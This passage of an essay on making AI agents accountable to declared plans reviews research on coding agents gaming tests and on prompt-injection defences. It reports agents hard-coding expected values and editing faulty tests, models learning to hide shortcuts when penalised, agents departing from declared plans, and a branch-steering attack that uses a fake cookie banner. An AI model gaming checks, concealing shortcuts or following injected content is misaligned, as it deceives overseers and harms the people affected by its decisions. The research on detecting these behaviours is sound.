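Two people read the reasons without knowing which model had written them or what the checker had found. They agreed on 46 of the 49 cases before discussing the rest, and concluded that the agent had stated the cheat in 44, or 90 per cent. One agent wrote that it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

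The automatic check contradicted the agent's label in only three runs, and in all three the agent had also stated the cheat in a reason, so the check revealed nothing new. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest extending the check by requiring a type for file edits too. That would probably do little about the most common form of cheating, which is tailoring code to a faulty test. Such an edit is a lasting change to the code, so an agent that labeled it as one would be labeling it correctly.

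The experiment therefore supports demanding reasons more than it supports comparing labels with effects. The 90 per cent figure also depends on knowing which calls to check. The researchers used mechanical rules to identify the cheating, found the calls that carried it out, and then checked whether the reasons stated it. An ordinary reviewer would start with all 6,998 calls in the completed runs. At ten seconds a call, reading the reasons would take more than 19 hours, or about six hours for only the 2,126 calls recorded as changes. Another AI model could do the reading, but the paper does not report how often a reader would mistake an honest run for a cheating one. It also does not report how the same models behaved when they did not have to give reasons, so it cannot show whether the requirement reduced cheating.

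In the other five runs, the agents gave reasons that were long enough for the harness to accept but did not disclose the cheat. Three agents edited a test and described only the problem, as in "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The other two also changed their code and gave a general reason. A reader might well guess what had happened from the first kind of reason, but only by also looking at the edit.

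### Why the agents were so open

These agents had no evident motive to hide anything, since nothing happened to an agent whose reason revealed a cheat. They were asked to implement the function as described and to make the tests pass, and they could not honestly do both. An agent that hard-codes an answer "to pass the unit tests" may be describing what it took the job to be. Zhong and colleagues found that instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On one set of tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent when it was given stricter instructions to stop and explain any faulty test instead of working around it.

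Newer models have been just as open about cheating when asked. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on tasks from the same benchmark and recorded 55 cheats, all of them special cases written into the code. In the basic set-up, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on about 22 per cent of the impossible tasks, and Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on fewer than 3 per cent. When Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and why, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they had written almost no visible text.

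In some runs, Ghosh told Sonnet that an AI reviewer would check the full transcript for cheating. With this warning, its cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 8, and it still disclosed all eight when asked for a report. A second model identified all 55 cheats in the study from the final reports alone, while fixed rules applied to the record of each run caught 27.

These results support asking agents for reasons, but they do not show that the reasons have to come first. Ghosh asked after the work was finished and still got complete disclosure. A reason given beforehand helps stop a cheat only if somebody reads it in time. EPISTEME has a stricter mode that blocks a command labelled read-only if its text contains an instruction to change something, but it would not stop an agent that used the file tool and openly gave cheating as its reason.

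Agents disclose less clearly when they choose how to write about their work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which agents had exploited them. In 59.3 per cent of these runs, the agent's writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Most of these accounts, covering 42.7 per cent of all the runs, identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. A reviewer could learn from such an account that the agent had exploited a shortcut, but only by rejecting the agent's description of it as a success.

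These results might not hold if developers trained models against these checks. In the OpenAI and Google experiments described earlier, models penalised for revealing shortcuts in their reasoning learned to stop mentioning them but kept taking them. A coding agent trained in the same way could write "correct the handling of edge cases" where it now writes "hard-code the expected value", and its label would still be true. The 90 per cent rate is good evidence about two models that nobody had penalised for candour, but weak evidence about a model that has learned which reasons are penalised.

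### Plans of several steps

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write a plan for a whole task and then carry out the task with the plan available to them. Nothing forced the models to follow it. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; Mind2Web and WebArena, which involve using websites; and SWE-bench Verified, which involves repairing real software.

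One household plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. A scoring program discards any text that does not describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did, using rules about the kind of action and its object. The plan counts as kept only if every step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. Extra actions are allowed, so the agent's visit to a second countertop did not count against it. If it had skipped only the sink, the whole plan would have counted as broken.

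Across ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, the models kept between 22 and 45 per cent of their plans, except for Gemma 4, which kept 12 per cent on SWE-bench. On WebArena, the models kept between 42 and 68 per cent.

The models kept longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they kept 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline comes from the scoring, which requires every step to be correct. An agent that completes each step correctly 90 per cent of the time will keep 59 per cent of five-step plans and only 35 per cent of ten-step plans. But the scoring does not explain the whole decline. Gemma kept about half of its four- and five-step plans, so at a constant rate per step it should have kept roughly 36 per cent of those with six or seven, but it kept only 5 per cent. Longer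 plans may also involve harder tasks, and the agents had a limited number of actions to finish them in.

People find these judgements difficult too. Two people independently judged 100 of the household attempts and agreed on only 71, not much better than chance. The program agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. A tribunal might have the same trouble deciding whether an agent had followed a plan written in ordinary prose.

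Many of the departures were also allowed by the agent's own plan. The models chose a type of plan as well as its steps, and the most common type on the household tasks was "sequential", which lets the agent revise the remaining steps as it learns more. DeepSeek-V4 chose it for at least 107 of the 134 household tasks and kept about 30 per cent of those plans. The program compared the agent's actions with the original steps, so a permitted revision could count as a failure. Some plans listed alternatives, such as looking for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop, and an agent that finds the tomato in one place has no reason to look in the other.

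"Predefined" plans are the fairest test because an agent is supposed to follow them without replanning. On Mind2Web and SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 followed only 26 to 30 per cent of these plans. Permitted revisions therefore do not explain the whole gap, and an office should not assume that its agent will follow a plan just because the agent wrote it and called it fixed. Oota and colleagues also built software that runs each type of plan in its declared structure, so the agent cannot choose to depart from that structure.

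### Following a plan that somebody else wrote

Operators often write the plan themselves and put it in the agent's instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs, using four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the fix. They scored how many stages the agent performed, whether it began them in the right order, and whether it added other kinds of work. An agent that only found and changed the code had performed half of the plan.

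Some departures from the plan looked like reasonable ways to save effort. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault when the problem was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. Other departures may have happened because error messages and file contents piled up, making the plan a shrinking share of what the model was reading. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan every five steps, DeepSeek-V3 followed it more closely, the other models followed it about as well as before, and all four solved more problems. An office could easily repeat an agent's own declaration to it in the same way.

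Closer compliance helps only if the plan is sound. Agents given the standard plan with a stage removed generally did worse than agents given no plan, although much of the drop for one model, DeepSeek-R1, came from incorrectly formatted tool calls. Even with the full plan, agents failed some problems they solved without one, because they first wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial, and recommend monitoring compliance instead of maximising it.

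When Liu and colleagues gave agents no plan, Devstral-small, a model specialised in programming, still went through most of the standard stages, presumably because it was trained to work that way. If an agent would have done the same thing without the plan, its compliance is no evidence that the plan governed it. Testing this requires changing the plan and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues did so by telling agents to change the code before reproducing the fault. Devstral-small often reproduced the fault first anyway, so its apparent obedience to the original plan seems to have come from an existing tendency to work in that order.

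Broad stages are easier to recognise than whole plans. When two of the researchers labelled 320 individual actions by stage, they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automatic labels. A short list of types, like EPISTEME's, may therefore give reviewers a more dependable but less informative record than a detailed plan in prose.

### When a departure is a fault

Departing from a declaration is not the same as misbehaving. In 44 of the 49 runs with cheating, EPISTEME's agents declared the improper act and then did it. The agent that visited an extra countertop did something it had not declared, but nobody would object to the visit. A benefits office that ranked its agents by how closely they followed their plans could therefore give its best score to an agent that planned to suspend people for complaining and always did so.

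Sometimes an agent's action differs from what it declared because other software altered its command before the command reached the program that carries it out. If that software removes quotation marks, for example, an instruction to print the word "test" can become an instruction to print the contents of something named test. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell commands from developers' ordinary work on Windows computers. The shell tool in Anthropic's Claude Code altered 12 per cent of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text.

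A reviewer can easily blame the agent for the effects of an altered command, because an ordinary log contains the agent's original command and the result but not the altered version. In Yang and colleagues' study, a method that judged failures from such logs attributed 95.1 per cent of them to the model, although the software between the model and the computer had caused more than half. If an alteration made a read-only command overwrite a file, EPISTEME's label would misdescribe what happened, even though the agent had correctly declared the command it issued. Before treating a contradiction as misconduct, the office would need to know which command reached the computer.

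A declaration can also be wrong about the result. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) describes research agents that were allowed to make a change permanent only if they had already formed a hypothesis about it, with a prediction. In one of three small trials, an agent made a simulation run faster, but the mechanism it had proposed could not account for the improvement. Because the agent had committed to its explanation beforehand, the mismatch was visible in the record, whereas a log of successful changes would have omitted it. Punishing the agent for the mismatch would make little sense, but a reviewer should trust the explanation less.

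For the benefits office, a departure from the plan matters mainly for its effect on the claimant. Suppose the agent plans to read the income, remove any one-off back payments, check for a hardship exemption and then suspend the payment. Checking the exemption before the income makes no difference, but skipping the exemption check could leave someone without money they are entitled to, even if every other step matches the plan. The office could identify in advance the checks that protect claimants and have the harness refuse a suspension until the agent has completed them. It could let the agent do the other steps in any order, and require a new declaration if the agent has a good reason to leave out a protected step.

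## Executable plans, where the declaration is what runs

Agents often departed from their own plans when they were free to. An office can prevent this by having the model write its plan as a program that ordinary software runs. The agent then has to do what it declared, because only the program can make tool calls.

### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent reads the result of each tool call before it chooses the next one, so anything it reads can change what it does. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a design in which the model writes the whole plan from the user's request before it sees any outside data. If a web page then tells the agent to send the user's chat history to a stranger, that instruction can't add a step because the plan is already written. Text on the page can still corrupt the data that a step uses. If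 the plan is to find a company's latest report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the website where the agent finds the report can still get a fraudulent link into that email.

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, addresses both problems. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, the system treats the user's request as trusted, and the model that plans from it never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, does that reading. A malicious email might make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't give the planning model new instructions.

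To catch the wrong address, CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function checks the labels on the values the call would use and either allows or denies it. For example, one function allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source, such as the user. It returns a one-line reason when it denies the change, but gives no reason when it allows it.

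### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's functions check one call at a time, just before it happens. This makes it hard to enforce a rule that an agent must eventually close every ticket it opens, because no single call breaks that rule. It also means that a plan whose last step is forbidden fails only after the earlier steps have run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs.

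Suppose the benefits office's planning model writes this program:

```
income = read_income(claimant)
back_pay = read_back_payments(claimant)
if income - back_pay > 1200:
    suspend_payment(claimant)
    send_notice(claimant)
else:
    close_review(claimant)
```

The office has a rule that there must be no suspension without prior notice. CaMeLoT expresses such rules in computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for statements about the paths a program could take. The rule would be:

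```
AG(call_suspend_payment -> send_notice_called)
```

"AG" means "at every point on every path". The term before the arrow is true when the program is suspending a payment, and the term after it is true once the program has sent a notice. The formula therefore requires that whenever the program suspends a payment, it has already sent the notice.

CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite set of states, roughly one for each step, with links showing which state can follow which. At the "if" line the path divides, and CaMeLoT treats both branches as possible without considering the income. It handles loops in a similar way, as a free choice between going round again and leaving, which keeps the number of states finite. A program called a model checker then searches for a path that breaks the rule. Here it would find one, and would return it as a counterexample:

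```
read_income           notice sent: no
read_back_payments    notice sent: no
over the limit        notice sent: no
suspend_payment       notice sent: no    (rule broken)
```

CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into written feedback and asks the planning model to repair the program. In this case the model only has to swap two lines:

```
if income - back_pay > 1200:
    send_notice(claimant)
    suspend_payment(claimant)
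```

The program starts to read the claimant's income only after the checker runs again and finds no path that breaks the rule. If the model can't produce an acceptable plan within a fixed number of attempts, nothing runs.

Writing the rule as "no suspension until the office has sent a notice" with CTL's "until" operator would make it stricter, even though it sounds the same. That operator also requires the office to send a notice eventually on every path, so it would reject the repaired program, which rightly sends no notice to people under the limit.

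The repaired program suspends the payment a moment after sending the notice, which satisfies the rule but gives the claimant no time to reply. Meijer gives a similar example in *Guardians of the Agents*. A user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent's plan deletes every text file. The plan passes a check that requires only that those two files are gone, so Meijer adds a requirement that all other files stay as they were.

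The benefits office could require 14 days between notice and suspension, but CaMeLoT could not check this from a condition in the program, because it ignores what conditions test. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that considers what they test. In its example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking only if the customer made it within the past 24 hours and has not yet flown any part of it. The agent's plan tests the 24 hours correctly but doesn't test whether the customer has flown, so an automated prover rejects it before it runs. The same method could reject a benefits program that might suspend a payment less than 14 days after the notice.

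### How well the checks worked

Nikolaou and colleagues first tried to reproduce CaMeL's security rules for AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, travel and office work. They fully expressed 22 of the 28 rules in a form that CaMeLoT can check before a plan runs. The other six depend on facts that exist only when the plan runs, such as who currently has access to a file.

They then ran both systems on 97 ordinary tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans and nobody attacking.

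| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan, and it worked | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| The plan succeeded only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| The plan succeeded only under CaMeL | 7 |

The table shows that the two systems mostly agreed. Both blocked 17 plans for requests that involved no attack. Another 22 plans passed the checks but were wrong. Binding an agent to its plan does not correct these errors, although a stronger planning model would probably make fewer of them.

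Another test was based on the work of a security analyst who investigates alerts and can cut a computer off from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules, one safe plan and seven unsafe versions of that plan. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. A large gap was inevitable because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

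In more useful tests, Haiku wrote plans from requests that invited it to break the rules. In one, the user said time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT caught the unsafe plan in all four of these tests. For the benefits office, this means a caseworker in a hurry could not simply tell the agent to leave out the notice.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request to check that a plan does what the user asked. A model chooses from ten fixed forms, such as "B only after A", and ordinary code translates its choice into CTL. This method identified exactly the required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks.

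One of these derived rules shows an important limit. The user asked the agent to check recent transactions and change a password if anything looked suspicious. The rule required only that changing the password remain possible after the agent had read the transactions. It omitted the user's reason for the change, that something looked suspicious, so a plan that always changed the password would pass.

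Soteria keeps the conditions, but by default it doesn't make the agent follow the plan. The model receives the checked plan as a list of remaining steps and can still try to call any tool, but a separate monitor blocks calls that break a rule. In tests by He and colleagues, the full system had no violations in 207 tasks. Most of this result came from the monitor. Without it, agents with checked plans committed 12 violations on 50 airline tasks using GPT-5.4-mini and 22 using Gemini 3 Flash. With unchecked plans, written without Soteria's library of ready-made procedures, they committed 13 and 27.

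The plans seemed to help agents finish their work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation under Soteria, against 56 per cent under the best alternative. But a checked plan doesn't bind an agent that can ignore it. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan, which is closer to what a declaration requirement needs.

### Binding conduct and binding reasons

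When an interpreter runs the plan, nobody has to check whether the agent did what it declared. The program never reads the address, so a reviewer doesn't have to rerun the benefits agent on altered files to find out whether the unreported move triggered the suspension. The reviewer can establish by reading seven lines that "income over 1,200" is an operative reason under the removal test.

The condition is a reason only in a limited sense, though. It determines whose payment stops, but it doesn't explain why an income over 1,200 should stop it. In the benefits case, the office's rules explain this. Without them, the condition would be no better than one that suspended every claimant whose reference number was divisible by seven, which would also determine whose payments stop and be just as easy to read, but wouldn't justify stopping them.

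The *Chenery* litigation shows that a program can leave out the reasons that determine whether a decision is upheld. Programs for the SEC's two orders would have contained much the same test, barring managers who bought shares during the reorganisation from sharing in the new company on equal terms. Yet the Supreme Court rejected the first order and upheld the second, because the SEC had given different reasons for applying that test.

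An executable plan binds only conduct, so an office with discretion also needs a constraint like the Chenery rule, which binds an agency to its justification. The program can show that income decided the suspension, but somebody still has to explain why the office chose that test. The official who sets the limit can best explain that choice, since the agent only applies the limit.

Del Rosario and colleagues call a plan written in advance an "auditable artifact of the agent's intent". The plan can be audited, but "intent" is too strong a word. *Accountable Algorithms*, an article about the legal oversight of automated decisions, asks how anyone could judge the intent of a piece of software. With an executable plan, it is more useful to ask why a person or model chose it.

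### Why this plan

Suppose 1,000 claimants have incomes over the limit, and a caseworker asks the agent to review only the 50 who have complained about the office. The agent runs the correct program on each of them and suspends 50 payments. Every income figure is accurate, and every suspension follows from the declared condition. But those 50 people would still be receiving money if they had not complained, so the complaints also helped cause the suspensions, even though they appear nowhere in the program. CaMeL would not prevent this, because it trusts the user's request and is designed to protect the user from other people.

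The planning model can also introduce a hidden reason. If it writes a new program for each claimant, it might include a line that subtracts back payments for most people but omit it when the request describes someone as difficult. The agent would still follow the shorter program, and a reviewer who saw only that program might not notice the omission.

The altered-file test can detect this, but the office has to apply it to the planning stage. The office would remove the word "difficult" from the request, have the model write the program again several times, and see whether the missing line came back. Programs are easier to compare than prose rationales because a reviewer can run them on the same invented claimants and look for different results.

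The office would also have to keep the drafts. A caseworker could ask for ten plans and run the one that suspended the most people, and a log of tool calls would not show the other nine. CaMeLoT's repairs also produce drafts. If the planning model repeatedly produced plans that suspended payments without notice, and produced an acceptable one only after the checker rejected those, a reviewer would want to know.

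For routine decisions, the office can avoid much of this by running one program on the full list of claimants. Nobody can then adjust the test for a particular person. The remaining choices, such as where to set the limit, are general ones that officials can publish and defend. A single program works less well for tasks where each step depends on what the agent has just found. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no study that could guarantee in advance the safety of plans for such tasks.

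### Conditions that ask a model

A plan is much less informative if its conditions depend on a model's judgement. Suppose the third line of the benefits program were:

```
if ask_model("Is this claimant hiding income?", file) == "yes":
```

The interpreter would follow this program as exactly as the original, and the payment would still depend on a declared condition. But the model that answers the question reads the whole file, including the address history and the complaints, and any of it might affect the answer. To find out what mattered, a reviewer would again have to alter files. The claimant would be no better off than with an unreliable prose rationale, and perhaps worse off, because "yes" contains no fact to dispute.

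CaMeL's separation of the two models does not solve this problem. The second model cannot suspend a payment, but the program will suspend one whenever that model returns "yes". CaMeLoT would also allow the suspension, as long as the program sent the notice first, because it treats the condition as an open choice whatever the condition tests.

*SPA* (2026) describes a planning language that excludes arbitrary computation from conditions, so that a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. Soteria's more permissive language lets a plan call a model for open-ended reasoning.

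The office can still use models in its plans, since they are useful for reading documents. A model could find the monthly income on a scanned payslip, and ordinary code could compare that figure with 1,200. If the model misread the payslip, the claimant could point to the correct figure. The claimant would have no such line to point to if the plan asked the model whether they were hiding income and it wrongly answered yes.

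The office should also pass the income figure to the suspension tool, along with the claimant's name. CaMeLoT's rules about untrusted data apply to the values a tool call receives. The original program uses the income only in the condition, so a rule against suspending people on unverified figures would have no figure to check. If the tool received the figure, the rule could block any figure that a model had extracted and nobody had confirmed.

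### Plans that a person has signed

In the work discussed so far, the model writes the declaration. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes that a person write and sign it instead, and that software enforce it on the agent. The name comes from the Italian law of mandate, under which one person authorises another to act on their behalf.

A signed mandate lists the tools an agent may use, the values it may give them, any limits on quantity and how long the permission lasts. A manager at the benefits office might let the agent suspend payments to claimants with incomes over 1,200, up to 40 times a week until 31 March, and require a person to confirm each suspension that affects a family with children. A separate program permits each tool call, refers it to a person or denies it, and it denies anything the mandate does not cover. No model takes part in that decision. The agent can pass on to other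 agents only the same permissions or narrower ones.

One justification for the Chenery rule is that accountable officials should have adopted the grounds for a decision. Here a named manager has adopted the income limit before the agent acts, which an agent's own declaration does not provide. But a mandate leaves the agent to choose what to do within its limits. An agent that suspended only people who had complained would stay within this mandate if their incomes were high enough. Racioppi accepts this, writing that the constraints "bound *authority*, not *judgment*".

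A mandate can also state a purpose, such as "preventing overpayments", which the software copies into every log entry. Racioppi describes no way to test whether a call serves that purpose, so the purpose is recorded but not enforced. The manager can approve an action after the software has denied it or referred it to a person. The approval becomes a new log entry and leaves the old one unchanged, so a reviewer who wants to disregard later reasons can tell which they are. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi reports no measurements of how well it works.

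A signature also binds only what the enforcing software checks. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that pay with digital currency. A mandate for such a payment can specify the seller, the order, the amount and the company that will submit the payment, but the software that moves the money checks only the fields in a separate message signed by the payer's digital wallet. In the most common arrangement, those fields do not identify the order or the company. Someone who obtained the signed message could submit the payment themselves, or present it as payment for a different order at the same price. In the paper's sample of 26,653 completed payments, 98.7 per cent had used a method that let anyone holding the message submit it. The paper did not measure how often anyone abused this method.

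The benefits office could make the same mistake with its rule about notice. Mandato's constraints apply to the contents of a single call and to conditions such as the time of day, but they cannot require one call to come before another. The manager could require every suspension to include the reference number of a notice, but this would not prove the notice existed. It would be safer for the manager to sign the whole program after a checker approves it, and for the harness to run only programs with a valid signature.

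The record should also show what the manager approved. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' identities, uses one marker for an action within a mandate and another for an action that a person has specifically approved. If the office's log used the same marker for both, the manager's signature in January could be mistaken for approval of a suspension in March that no person had looked at.

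## When a declared plan has to change

An agent that has to declare its plan before it reads anything must guess what it will find. If it guesses wrong and the plan can't be changed, it will either fail or carry out a mistaken plan. But if it can rewrite the plan at any moment, the declaration doesn't restrain it, because it can declare whatever it was about to do.

Suppose the benefits agent declares a plan for one claimant. It will look up the claimant's income with a payroll service, send a notice giving the figure, wait 14 days for a reply, look up the income again, and suspend the payment if the figure is still over 1,200. On the fifth day, the payroll service withdraws the office's access. On the sixth, the agent finds the unreported move. The office needs a rule to decide whether either event justifies a new plan.

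### Commitments that can bend

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman gives two reasons why people plan ahead. Thinking takes time, and people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions. A plan helps with neither if people keep reconsidering it, so they normally leave their plans alone. But they can still change them, and Bratman asks what kinds of new information should make them reconsider.

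Someone has to reconsider a plan on learning that they cannot carry it out, but normally not on finding a further reason in its favour. Other cases are less clear. A person arriving at the theatre might discover that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either discovery gives them some reason to reconsider, but reconsidering takes effort and may upset other arrangements. It can be reasonable for them to see the play even if they would have chosen the quartet had they been deciding from scratch.

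By these standards, the agent must reconsider if it loses the payroll service, because it can no longer look up the income a second time. The unreported move does not require it to reconsider, because the move only adds a reason to suspend a payment that the agent already expects to suspend. The agent could reasonably ignore a faster source of income data, as with the quartet.

An agent can change part of a plan and keep the rest. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman describes a student who keeps the plan to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. Similarly, now that the payroll service is gone, the benefits agent could ask the claimant for payslips and still suspend the payment only if the income is over the limit.

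Bratman thinks that people should drop a plan when they would obviously do better without it, even after counting the time and effort of rethinking, unless they have reason to distrust their own judgement. But he suggests that a stricter rule may be appropriate for someone designing a machine. The designer can choose whichever rule works best over the long run, even if the machine will sometimes keep to a plan it would do better to drop.

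Like the designer, the benefits office may have good reason to distrust its agent's view that a change is obviously an improvement, so it could forbid the agent to rewrite plans by itself. But claimants would then be worse off whenever the agent was right. An agent that is not allowed to change its plan should therefore still be able to stop and ask a person.

### How much can be settled in advance

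The need to revise a plan depends on how many tasks an agent can plan without first seeing the environment it will act in. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Baya that writes a complete program before it has access to the website it will use. They sort web tasks by how well each one suits this approach.

For some tasks, ordinary code can do everything. An agent can add the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart by searching, sorting and adding the first result. Other tasks have fixed steps, but one of them, such as summarising product reviews, needs a model's judgement. The remaining tasks have steps that depend on what the agent finds. In Chow and colleagues' example, a user tells an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says.

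No useful program can list the steps of that last task before the agent has read the email. The agent could declare that it will do what the email asks, but this would permit almost anything. The user could instead ask for the email, read it, and then make a new request that the agent can plan. This takes longer, but a person chooses the actions.

Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds may be rare. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) examined WebArena, a widely used set of tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. They found that ordinary code could complete 81 per cent of the tasks, that the other 19 per cent needed a model's judgement inside a fixed program, and that none had steps that depended on what the agent found. They assumed that every website offered a complete and documented set of functions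 for software to call, and they did not test a working agent. The absence of such tasks also partly reflects how people write benchmarks, because a task with a known right answer is usually better defined than many real requests.

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 WebArena tasks with three models, and compared it with agents that chose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average time per task | Average model cost per task |
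|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 327 seconds | $0.70 |
| Step by step, with website functions and a browser | 66.7% | 87 seconds | $0.34 |
| Step by step, with a browser only | 55.1% | 60 seconds | $0.16 |

Planning in advance did not reduce success here, although it took nearly four times as long as the better of the two alternatives. Baya beat the better step-by-step agent by 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, and with Luna it lost on both shopping sites. Some jobs are easier in a browser. A person can repeat an old order by clicking "Reorder", while a program may have to find the order, create a cart, add the item, and supply the delivery and billing details.

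Baya also needed a lot of preparation, because the researchers had to build each website's set of functions by hand. The sites' own functions were incomplete or badly documented, and the forum's were enough for only a third of its tasks. This preparation would be a serious obstacle for an agent that had to use unfamiliar websites, but less of one for a benefits office, which controls its own systems and probably already has separate functions for reading an income and suspending a payment.

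Only 11 of the 627 programs that Chow and colleagues analysed called a model while running, and about a sixth used a simple program for matching similar text. A reviewer could therefore check the conditions in nearly all of them by reading the code.

### A branch for everything

Planning in advance is much harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A click at the same point can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is there, and the planning model has no access to the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. The planning model writes branches for what might appear. During the task, a second model checks the screen, for example for a cookie banner, and the results determine which branch runs.

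These plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on the simpler AgentDojo tasks, and were about four times as long. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

The extra branches did not fully make up for planning without seeing the screen. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved when it could look at the screen before each action. With the plan fixed in advance, the system solved 28 per cent of them on a single attempt and 57 per cent when only one of five attempts had to succeed. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to the benefits office, which cannot make five attempts at suspending someone's payment and keep the best result. Stronger planning models did better, so newer ones may narrow the gap.

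Most of these branches, such as how to close a cookie banner, do not matter for accountability. But an office could write its decisions in the same way. Suppose its plan is to suspend a claimant's payment if the income looks reliable, refer the claimant to the fraud team if they seem uncooperative, continue the payment if they seem to be in hardship, and otherwise ask for more documents. A model reads the whole file and decides which description fits.

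The agent would always follow this plan, but the plan includes nearly everything a caseworker could do. The important choice is now which branch to take, and the agent would make it, so the plan would restore most of the discretion the declaration was meant to remove. As with any condition a model judges, the record would not show what determined that choice.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan already has a branch for closing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's website without leaving its plan. Neither of the two defences the researchers tried reliably prevented such attacks.

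The office should therefore focus less on the number of branches in a plan than on which branches affect the claimant and what selects them. It could allow dozens of branches for finding a payslip but only one that leads to a suspension, with a condition that ordinary code can test. If the plan does not cover a situation, the agent should stop. A short plan that sometimes requires the agent to stop is more informative as a declaration than a long one that always lets it continue.

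### Repair, replan or abandon

When part of a plan fails, the agent can repair it, write a new plan, or abandon the task and hand it to a person. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) uses a theoretical model to work out when each choice is best. The model's numbers are not estimated from real agents, but it helps explain what would keep an agent committed to its plan.

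The choice depends first on how many steps the failure affects. Tewari counts the failed step and every later step that depends on it. If a plan has 30 steps in a single chain, a failure at a random step affects 15.5 steps on average. If the same steps form three independent chains of ten, the average is 5.5.

As the damage spreads, repair costs more and produces a worse plan than starting again would. Writing a new plan costs the same whatever the damage, but it usually changes much more of the old plan. Tewari therefore adds a price for each change, which represents the trouble it causes to people who relied on the old plan, such as a supervisor who had approved it. The options are worth:

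```
repair    = best plan's value - lost quality - repair cost
            - price x changes made by repairing
new plan  = best plan's value - planning cost
            - price x changes made by replanning
abandon   = value of the alternative
```

The best policy is generally to repair the plan when the damage is below some threshold. Above it, the agent should write a new plan, or abandon the task if the alternative is worth more. But if switching to a new plan has large enough drawbacks, repair is better than replanning however bad the damage is.

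This example uses Tewari's illustrative figures. Suppose 30 steps remain, the best available plan is worth 40, and a failure damages half the steps. Repairing the plan costs 2.6 and leaves it worth 2.8 less than the best plan, while making a new plan costs 3. If each action added or removed counts as a change, repair makes 3.75 changes on average and replanning makes 24.

| Price per change | Repaired plan | New plan, if planning costs 3 | New plan, if planning is free |
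|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.2 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| 0.3 | 33.4 | 29.8 | 32.8 |

With no penalty for changes, the new plan is better than the repair by about 2.44, after subtracting a penalty of 3 for planning. It makes 20.25 more changes than the repair, so a penalty of 0.12 per change (2.44 divided by 20.25) makes the two equal. Without the planning penalty, the new plan's advantage grows to 5.44, and the penalty per change has to reach 0.27 to cancel it. At a penalty of 0.2 per change, the agent should repair the old plan if the planning penalty applies and replace it if not.

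As planning takes less effort, the only thing that keeps the agent to its plan is what it loses by changing it. If planning takes no effort and the agent loses nothing by changing its plan, its best policy is to write a new plan after every disturbance. The effort of thinking was one of Bratman's two reasons for leaving plans alone, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) relied on it in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* when they designed an artificial agent whose plans would limit how much further reasoning it had to do.

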